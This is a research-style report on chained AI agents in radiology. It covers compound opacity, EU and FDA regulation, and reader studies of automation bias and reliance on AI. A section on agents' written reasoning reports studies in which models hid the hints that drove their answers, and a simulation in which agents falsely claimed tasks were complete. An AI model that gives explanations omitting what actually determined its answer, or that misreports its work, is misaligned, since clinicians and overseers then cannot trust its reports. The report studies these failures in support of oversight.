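Salehi and colleagues argue that if two agents are each 80% interpretable, the system they form is less than 80% interpretable, because their interaction also needs explaining. They call the effect multiplicative but don't calculate a figure. Simple multiplication would give 64% for two agents and 21% for the seven in the stroke scenario.

These percentages mean little without a way to measure interpretability, and there is no agreed scale. One possible measure is how often a radiologist who has seen an agent's explanation can predict how the agent's output would change with a different input. If the radiologist is right 80% of the time for each of two agents, they are right about both between 60% and 80% of the time, or 64% if the mistakes are independent. On this measure, understanding both agents is always at least as hard as understanding the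 harder one.

Predicting the final result doesn't always require predicting the first agent's exact score. If the second agent only uses whether the ASPECTS is at least 6, it doesn't matter whether the radiologist expected the first agent to give 8 or 9. If the screen shows the first agent's score, the radiologist only has to predict the second agent's behaviour, and the figure returns to 80%.

The claim is therefore plausible if it is about fully explaining how a system works, but it doesn't show that radiologists are worse at judging the system's conclusions. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is conceptual and that their scenarios don't come from a systematic study of real failures. They also say the problem may be less severe if agents work in parallel and a simple rule combines their outputs. A stroke chain that applied the DEFUSE 3 rule to separate scan results would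 nearly fit that description.

### Judging the conclusion without the reasoning

Radiologists already rely on many processes they cannot retrace, including the calculations that turn X-ray measurements into a CT image. They can often check a conclusion against the scan without knowing how the software reached it. If the software reports a blocked artery and the angiogram clearly shows the dye stopping there, the radiologist has little need to know the software's reasoning.

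Such a check is useful because the errors of people and software overlap only partly, as *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes. The paper also argues that the radiologist must keep the authority to override the software. But the check is weaker if seeing the AI's answer first influences the radiologist's reading. It also works poorly for a conclusion that isn't visible on the scan, such as an exact core volume.

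A chain can be easier to check than one large model. If a single model processed all three stroke scans and returned only "thrombectomy not advised", the radiologist would not learn that the plain CT and the perfusion scan supported different conclusions. The chain shows both results, so the radiologist can see that they conflict and review those scans.

This advantage depends on the screen showing the results that the next step used. If the radiologist corrects an ASPECTS from 7 to 5 after the integration step has run, the screen will show the corrected score next to a suggestion based on the old one unless the software runs that step again. The software may also have analysed a different reconstruction from the one in the viewer, as in the hospitals described earlier.

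### Whether an agent's written reasoning can be trusted

When a language-model agent writes out its reasons, a radiologist can check some of them against the scan. For example, if the agent writes that it discounted the ASPECTS because of motion blur, the radiologist can look for the blur. But the written reasons may leave out what determined the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in some tests they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

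In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, gave models trained to reason at length the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought a certain answer was right. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model had clearly used it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were also longer on average, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily honest.

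Both studies tested older models on exam-style questions, so the rates may be quite different for current models in radiology. The findings imply that an agent in a diagnostic chain could follow a suggestion in the referral letter and then explain its answer entirely in terms of the image. A radiologist could confirm that every statement about the image is true and still not know that the letter influenced the answer.

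Hospitals could use the same method to test a chain before relying on it. They could rerun past cases with one input changed, such as an ASPECTS of 4 instead of 8, and check whether the suggestion changes as the written reasons imply. If an agent's written reasons list the score as decisive but its suggestion is the same with either score, that explanation is wrong.

Messages between agents are better evidence of what information each agent had. Salehi and colleagues suggest that agents communicate in ordinary language, which would leave a record that people can read. If the next agent receives only the message, the message shows what information it had. In the lung cancer scenario, a radiologist could read the message to see whether the doubt about the nodule reached the staging agent, but not how that agent used it.

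An automatic log of an agent's actions is also more reliable than the agent's own account of them. In the Charité simulation described earlier, about a quarter of the high-severity errors were false claims that a task was complete. A reader could miss such a claim in a fluent summary but could catch it by checking the log.

### Human oversight and transparency in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include AI that is itself a medical device and must pass an assessment by an outside body, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*. Most software that analyses scans for diagnosis falls into this category.

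Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The manufacturer's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or override it. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically.

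None of these articles expressly requires that a radiologist be able to reconstruct how every component contributed to a recommendation. A manufacturer could argue that clear results, known error rates and an override button are enough, and a regulator could reply that nobody can interpret a thrombectomy suggestion properly without knowing what it was based on. Salehi and colleagues consider it unsettled how regulators will apply the transparency rules to systems with compound opacity.

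Article 25 deals more directly with chains. If a company builds another supplier's component into a high-risk system, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amends the Act so that breaching this duty can lead to fines. A manufacturer could use such an agreement to obtain thresholds or confidence scores from an upstream supplier, although the Act doesn't specifically mention these.

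Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and they postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year:

| Medical AI system | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New to the market from 2 August 2028 | Immediately |
| Already on the market by then | Only if its design changes significantly |
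| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

If a company sells a stroke product before August 2028 and barely changes it afterwards, the product might never have to meet the requirements, unless it is intended for public authorities. Whether public authorities include public hospitals could matter a great deal, since those hospitals treat most stroke patients in many EU countries.

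Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, although the amendments softened this duty. If a manufacturer intends a device to be used with other equipment, the EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires the whole combination to be safe and not to impair the performance of its parts.

The high-risk rules may never fully apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting these devices from all but a few provisions of the AI Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The July amendments made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices. The Commission's proposal is part of a separate reform of device law. The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. The committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee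 approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform is not yet law.

Critics say such an exemption would leave a gap. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to an earlier attempt to make the same change, arguing that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. TÜV-Verband represents German inspection companies, some of which earn money from independent checks. On the day of the vote, it warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

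In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe argues that the bodies that already assess medical devices can check the AI requirements as part of the same process. This would avoid duplicate assessments, but it would protect patients equally well only if device law ends up with equivalent requirements for oversight, transparency and logging.

### How the FDA treats products that are later combined

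Most AI products for radiology reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA reviews a product for the use its manufacturer intends, so a clearance for software that measures the core volume doesn't cover another company's software that uses the volume to recommend treatment.

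A company that sells a combination of separately cleared products as a new product with its own intended use generally needs a new clearance, and the FDA can ask for evidence on the whole chain. In guidance from 2017, the FDA asks manufacturers of devices designed to exchange data to test the connection and tell users about its limits. But the FDA generally regulates manufacturers, not medical practice, so if a hospital connects separately cleared products for its own patients, the FDA may not review the combination.

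US law also considers whether a clinician can check a recommendation. Certain decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if it lets clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the three image-analysis steps of the stroke chain are still devices. It is less clear whether a separate integration step that received only their results would be exempt, though it probably wouldn't qualify if its weighting were secret.

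A cleared product can also change after a hospital has connected it to others. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. An update that improves the core volume measurement could still shift it by a few millilitres, which could change the result of a downstream step with a fixed limit of 70 mL.

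## When clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting correct advice. Researchers usually measure both in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions.

Nearly all of these studies test a single AI output, not the result of a chain. Their findings apply to chains only if clinicians treat a chain's recommendation like any other advice and can spot its errors about as easily. In the stroke example, errors would be harder to spot if they came from the core volume, but easier if the chain displayed its intermediate results.

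### Studies of multi-step systems

No published reader study seems to have measured how often radiologists follow right and wrong recommendations from a multi-step diagnostic pipeline. The closest study is *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), in which three physicians judged AI answers to 315 cases with images, taken from sources such as medical exams and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as image analysis and literature search, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o.

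Without knowing which model had produced which answer, the physicians preferred the reasoning of the tool-using version of o3 in 84% of cases. They ranked its final answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for GPT-4o. In one case, a young woman with asthma had a racing heart. Both versions of o3 first chose adenosine, the standard drug, but the tool-using version looked up a guideline, found that adenosine is dangerous in asthma, and switched to another drug. A physician could see that step and check the guideline.

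Yan and colleagues also report over-reliance, which they define as ranking a wrong answer first. But the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong, so their choice may only have been the least bad. The physicians also never worked through a case both with and without the agent. The study therefore shows which answers physicians prefer but doesn't test whether an agent leads them to better or worse decisions.

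An experiment outside medicine tested reliance on a multi-step system more directly. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to check factual claims with an AI system that splits a claim into smaller facts, finds documents on each one and combines the results. Some participants worked through the same steps themselves, while others judged the whole claim at once.

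Working through the steps did not improve accuracy overall. It helped when the AI's advice was misleading, because participants who judged the steps well could detect the problem. But participants also relied on the AI less in general, and those who gave the steps little thought tended to reject good advice. Asking participants to consider each document's usefulness made the results worse, probably because it took too much mental effort. If radiologists respond similarly, showing them each step of an AI stroke-diagnosis pipeline could help them catch wrong suggestions but lead them to reject more right ones, especially when they are short of time.

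Research on newer radiology systems has mostly not established when clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice. *RadAgent* (2026) presents an agent that uses several tools to interpret chest CT scans, but mentions clinicians checking its intermediate findings only as a future possibility. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists who used a model that shows its reasoning reported needing 13 minutes per CT report instead of 26, but the paper notes that diagnostic accuracy and safety require separate evaluation.

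*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* is a reader study that covers one step of a possible multi-step pipeline. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested diagnoses from written descriptions of brain MRI scans. Radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases, 104 times correctly and 24 times wrongly. Even if every wrong change replaced a correct diagnosis, accuracy rose from 77% to 93%.

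### Following wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS categories, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They told the radiologists that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but they used no real AI. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

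| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested category was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right one about one time in five. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

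These figures overstate how much harm a real product would do. The radiologists did not rate the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 may have been hard to rate anyway. A wrong category also does not always change a patient's care, since categories 1 and 2 both lead to routine screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

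Clinicians follow wrong advice from people as well as from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert. Training may not prevent this. In another trial in the review, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those given a language model's advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

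### Missing what the AI misses

An AI tool can also mislead clinicians when it marks nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI product from Lunit, which marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

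The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. In the 14 cases where it missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from finding 10 of the cancers to finding five or six.

The eye-tracking results suggest that readers searched a little less when the AI did not mark the cancer. On these cases, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% is small compared with the fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

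The readers coped much better with false alarms. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. A likely reason is that some of the marks carried low scores, which may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal case with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

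The study was small, and all the readers used the AI in the second round, so the order of the rounds could have affected the results. The AI was also wrong in nearly half of the cases, far more often than in ordinary screening. Still, an older study described in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern. When detection software missed a cancer on a mammogram, 21% of readers using the software found the cancer, compared with 46% of readers working without the software.

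AI can still help readers overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study of mammography, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people.

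The net effect depends partly on how many cancers the AI misses. Suppose readers find 80% of the cancers that the AI marks when they read without it, and 90% when they read with it. For the cancers that the AI misses, take the 71% and 39% from the eye-tracking study. Of 100 cancers, readers would find:

| Cancers the AI misses | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | 85 |
| 24 | 78 | 78 |
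| 30 | 77 | 75 |

Only the 71% and 39% are measured, so the break-even point of 24 is an illustration. But it suggests a risk for chains that filter out findings at each step. The two-step search for tiny brain bleeds described earlier missed 29% of the bleeds after its second step. If readers relied on the absence of a mark as much as the mammography readers did, they might find fewer bleeds with the search than without it.

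### Rejecting advice that is right

Under-reliance on AI can be just as persistent as over-reliance. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to decide from MRI scans whether patients had clinically significant prostate cancer. Biopsies had established the right answers.

In the first experiment, the radiologists diagnosed each of 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The second experiment took place at least a month later. Each radiologist first received a summary of how accurate they and the AI had been, then diagnosed 100 cases with the AI's answer visible from the start. Fifty cases appeared in both experiments.

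| Cases | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all 75 | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second experiment, all 100 | – | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| Shared 50, first experiment | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Shared 50, second experiment | – | 64.7% | 70.0% |

The AI made the radiologists more accurate, but they would have been even more accurate if they had always accepted its answer. In the first experiment, they disagreed with it on an average of 22.6 cases each and changed their minds on only 4.6. When they kept their own diagnosis, they were right 44% of the time.

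Their reluctance is easier to understand given how often the AI was wrong when it disagreed with them. Overall, the AI was right on about 4.6 more cases than a radiologist working alone, so it was right in about 13.6 of the 22.6 disagreements, or 60%. A radiologist who had studied the scan and felt sure of the diagnosis could reasonably hesitate to change it based on advice that was wrong 40% of the time.

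The larger loss came from not knowing which disagreements the AI had got right. A radiologist who followed the AI only in those disagreements would have been right on 81% of the 75 cases. The radiologists were right on 66% with AI, and would have been right on 69% if they had always followed it.

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy did not solve this problem. On the 50 shared cases, the radiologists were no more accurate in the second experiment than in the first. They followed the AI slightly more often overall, but were right only 35% of the time when they overruled it. The second experiment changed both the feedback and the timing of the AI's answer, so it cannot separate their effects. With only eight radiologists, it could also have missed a small benefit.

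Combining several people's decisions worked better. In the first experiment, the eight radiologists' majority vote, taken after they had seen the AI's answers, was right in 73.3% of cases, compared with 69.3% for the AI. In the second experiment, the vote was slightly less accurate than the AI.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a system that performs much better than they do. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an old model, but greater accuracy alone would not help physicians recognise when to follow a model's advice.

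*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) identifies two mistakes behind such results. Radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Treating them as independent makes agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is, as with models that share a source. This mistake could be worse with a chain that shows several results based on one scan.

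Clinicians are sometimes right to reject AI advice. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists used AI to look for fractures in children with brittle bone disease. Most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. So the share of advice that clinicians reject does not show whether they rely on AI too little or too much.

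The same problem affects data from everyday practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists had read for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or become less critical of it. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

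### Why an accurate tool can seem unreliable

Radiologists often judge a tool by the share of its alerts that turn out to be real, called the positive predictive value. This value falls when abnormal cases are rare, as the e-ASPECTS example showed. In 2021, a US emergency department tried software that detects blocked brain arteries on CT angiography. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92%. Yet the radiologists considered it inaccurate, and the hospital stopped using it.

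Only 2 of the 48 patients had a blocked artery. The software flagged both, but it also flagged about 4 of the other 46, so two out of three alerts were false. The manufacturer had reported that 95–98% of alerts were real, based on patient groups in which 45–62% had a blockage. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the alerts for 1,000 patients would be:

| Patients with a blockage | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
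|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 40 | 93% |
| 200 | 200 | 64 | 76% |
| 40 | 40 | 77 | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 79 | 11% |

The software makes the same kinds of mistakes in every row, but the rows differ in how many healthy patients could trigger a false alert for each patient with a blockage. A radiologist who knows only the 92% specificity may expect most alerts to be real and, after a few false ones, conclude that the software is faulty.

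The hospital may still have had good reason to remove it. A sensitivity of 100% based on only two blockages is very uncertain, and checking false alerts takes time that the benefit may not justify. But if radiologists begin to dismiss alerts because most are false, they may also dismiss a real one.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for brain bleeds. Only 18% found false alerts rare enough to be acceptable, and 34% said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Half trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only 2 of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed, and software used this way can rarely correct a mistake.

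In the same survey, only 6% of the radiologists said they tended to check a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result. The eye-tracking experiment suggests that this may be more common than people realise. But the two studies involved different tools and readers, and Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that their survey measured opinions, not behaviour.

Chains can produce more or fewer false alerts than single tools, depending on how they combine the steps. A step that checks earlier alerts can remove many false ones, as in the earlier screening example. A stroke chain might instead send an alert whenever any of three tools finds something. If each tool has a specificity of 92% and their errors are independent, a patient with nothing wrong has a 22% chance of triggering at least one false alert (1 − 0.92³).

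### Wrong results in the patient's file

A radiologist may also worry about how a disagreement with AI will look later. Bernstein and colleagues tested whether keeping the AI's result on file affects decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the last three sessions, the radiologists saw what they believed were AI results. The researchers had made up these results, including 12 wrong ones that marked 8 healthy patients as abnormal and 4 cancer patients as normal.

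In one session, the radiologists believed that the hospital would delete the AI's results. In two others, they believed that it would keep them, and in one of these a box also marked the suspicious area. The table shows how often they made the wrong decision about the 12 patients whose AI result was wrong:

| What the radiologists saw | Cancer patients given no follow-up | Healthy patients sent for follow-up |
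|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results led to more errors in every session with AI. Keeping a result on file instead of deleting it raised unnecessary follow-up from 80.5% to 86.0%, a statistically significant difference. It also seemed to increase missed cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Adding a box significantly reduced missed cancers, possibly because radiologists put less effort into searching the images with boxes and had more attention left for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

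This was a pilot study. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed its purpose, and the figures for missed cancers come from only four X-rays read by five people. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them over an X-ray in a study, so the effect of a permanent record could be larger in clinical practice.

### How jurors judge disagreement with AI

Later experiments suggest that the worry about lawsuits is realistic. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The share of participants who sided with the patient's lawyers depended on the AI:

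| What participants learned | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. Telling them how often the AI makes mistakes made them more lenient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that without this information, people tend to think of AI as magic that never gets anything wrong.

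Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects these judgements. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist missed it. Nearly 75% of the jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

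Bernstein points out in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer. In the prostate study, deciding first and then reviewing the AI's answer took a median of 145 seconds per case, compared with 116 seconds when the answer was visible from the start. Accuracy on the shared cases was about the same.

Participants in these experiments judged short written cases instead of sitting through a trial, and the cases covered only missed abnormalities. The experiments don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy. Sánchez points out that a radiologist could be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI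 may have played a part.

A chain of AI tools could leave several conflicting results in the records. Suppose one tool flags a possible blocked artery, a later step dismisses it and the radiologist agrees with the later step. If the artery was blocked, a lawyer could argue that the radiologist ignored a correct alert. No experiment has shown how jurors would respond, but the results for single tools suggest that the alert could count against the radiologist.

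### What selective reliance requires

The same alert can justify opposite decisions depending on how reliable the tool is, so radiologists who don't know its reliability can't tell whether to follow it. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that an artery is blocked, and the software flags it. If the software flags 90% of blocked arteries and only 5% of open ones, the chance rises to 89%. If it flags 60% of blocked arteries and 40% of open ones, the chance rises only to 39%. The radiologist should probably change their mind in the first case but not in the second. This calculation assumes that the software's errors are independent of whatever led the radiologist to the 30% estimate.

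Without reliable figures, radiologists have to judge a tool by their impressions, which can lead them to trust it too much or too little. Ten right suggestions in a row, as at the start of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, can make a tool seem better than it is, since a tool that is wrong 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. In the emergency department, a few false alerts made the software seem worse than it was, even though it worked as advertised.

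Clinicians can use a tool for a long time without learning how reliable it is. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. An independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and often had no way of learning which patients it had missed.

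To rely on a tool selectively, a radiologist would need to know how often its positive and negative results are right among patients like their own, which cases it tends to get wrong, and how often it is right when it disagrees with a radiologist. They cannot learn this from overall accuracy. In the prostate study, the AI was right in 69% of all cases but in only about 60% of its disagreements with radiologists.

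For a chained recommendation, these figures must be measured on the whole chain. A radiologist who receives a thrombectomy suggestion based on a core volume of 72 mL and a blurred scan needs to know how often the chain is right in such cases.

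## Whether confidence scores and explanations improve clinicians' reliance

Software can add a confidence score or an explanation to help a radiologist judge a result. Ideally, either would make clinicians more willing to follow correct advice and less willing to follow wrong advice.

Clinicians' overall accuracy is not enough to tell whether confidence scores and explanations improve their reliance on AI. If the AI is right in nine cases out of ten, anything that makes clinicians follow it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Experiments therefore need to analyze responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Five recent experiments do this, but none tests a multi-step AI pipeline.

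### Marked regions and comparison images

Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 US physicians eight chest X-rays each. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. They first saw each X-ray on its own, then with a suggested diagnosis that they could accept, edit or reject. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but radiologists had prepared them. Each physician received six correct suggestions and two incorrect ones.

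Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own.

| | Boxes on the X-ray | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
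| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians were clearly more accurate with boxes than with comparison images. This may be because a box shows where to look, while a comparison image shows only a typical example of the disease. When physicians got correct advice about a broken rib, which can be hard to see, 64% gave the correct diagnosis with boxes and 46% with a comparison image. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two was small and could be due to chance.

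Across all eight X-rays, physicians were right about 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with comparison images. The advice was right 75% of the time, so physicians with boxes did about as well as they would have by accepting every suggestion.

The study also measured what Prinster and colleagues call "reliance without verification", which is how closely the final diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the time spent considering the advice. Roughly, a physician who fully accepts a suggestion after 10 seconds scores 10% per second, and one who takes 40 seconds scores 2.5% per second. Quick disagreement gives a negative score.

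Physicians who saw boxes scored higher on the measure of quick agreement, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. A box can make a real finding easy to confirm, so a physician who agreed quickly may still have checked the advice. But this cannot explain quick agreement with wrong advice, where a proper check should have led to doubt.

The experiment shows that boxes work better than comparison images when the advice is right. It had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either works better than a diagnosis without an explanation.

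### Heat maps

Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the AI, are the most common kind of explanation in medical imaging, according to *Fool Me Once?* (2024). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues (2026) in which heat maps seemed to protect radiologists from wrong advice.

Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. They read them first without AI, then with its recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heat maps. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. In half of the readings with altered recommendations, the radiologist saw the AI's answer before deciding, and in the other half, after deciding.

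| Response to an altered recommendation | AI alone | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it came first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Changed a correct first decision to match it | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Both kinds of error fell by about half. The effect appears smaller in the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other factors. The model's odds ratio of 0.56 for the first kind of error would correspond to a fall from the original 36.1% to about 24%, a reduction of a third.

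The least experienced radiologists improved most, with the first kind of error falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. With heat maps, the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. But there were only two radiologists at each level of experience. The heat maps were also shown in the last session, after everyone had read the mammograms twice and practiced with the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from that experience instead.

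### Why the two experiments differ

The results do not directly contradict each other, because the chest X-ray study compared two explanations and the mammography study compared an explanation with none. They also differ in several other ways:

| | Chest X-rays | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 220 physicians, mostly trainees | 6 breast radiologists |
| Decisions with wrong advice | 429 in total | 360 in each AI session |
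| Typical wrong advice | A different diagnosis | A category one step too high or too low |
| Measure of reliance | Speed of agreement or disagreement | Share of wrong advice followed |

The numbers of decisions are similar, but in the mammography study each radiologist made a sixth of the decisions, so one unusually cautious reader could noticeably change the result. The errors also differ. A radiologist may move a mammogram by one category after judging the same spot only slightly differently, while a clinician who accepts pneumonia as the diagnosis for a collapsed lung misses the actual problem.

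How well the explanations matched the wrong advice may matter even more. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists drew the boxes to fit the suggested diagnosis, so even a wrong suggestion came with apparent evidence. In the mammography study, the researchers altered the AI's recommendation. If the heat maps still came from its original analysis, some would not have matched the altered category, and the mismatch could have warned the radiologists. A real AI error would give less warning, because the heat map and the recommendation would come from the same mistaken analysis.

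Despite this result, Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that heat maps can make a wrong assessment more convincing. On this view, radiologists should treat a heat map as a reason to look again, never as reassurance.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found that heat maps did little good in an experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. The 94 participants were students and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. Each participant looked for abnormalities in about three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, answering once without AI, once after seeing a heat map and once after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

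The researchers used an AI system that was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

| | Accuracy without AI | After the heat map | After the diagnosis and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |

The heat map alone did not improve accuracy, and it significantly reduced accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. Participants did better once they saw the AI's diagnosis, but only when it was right. Wrong AI advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3.

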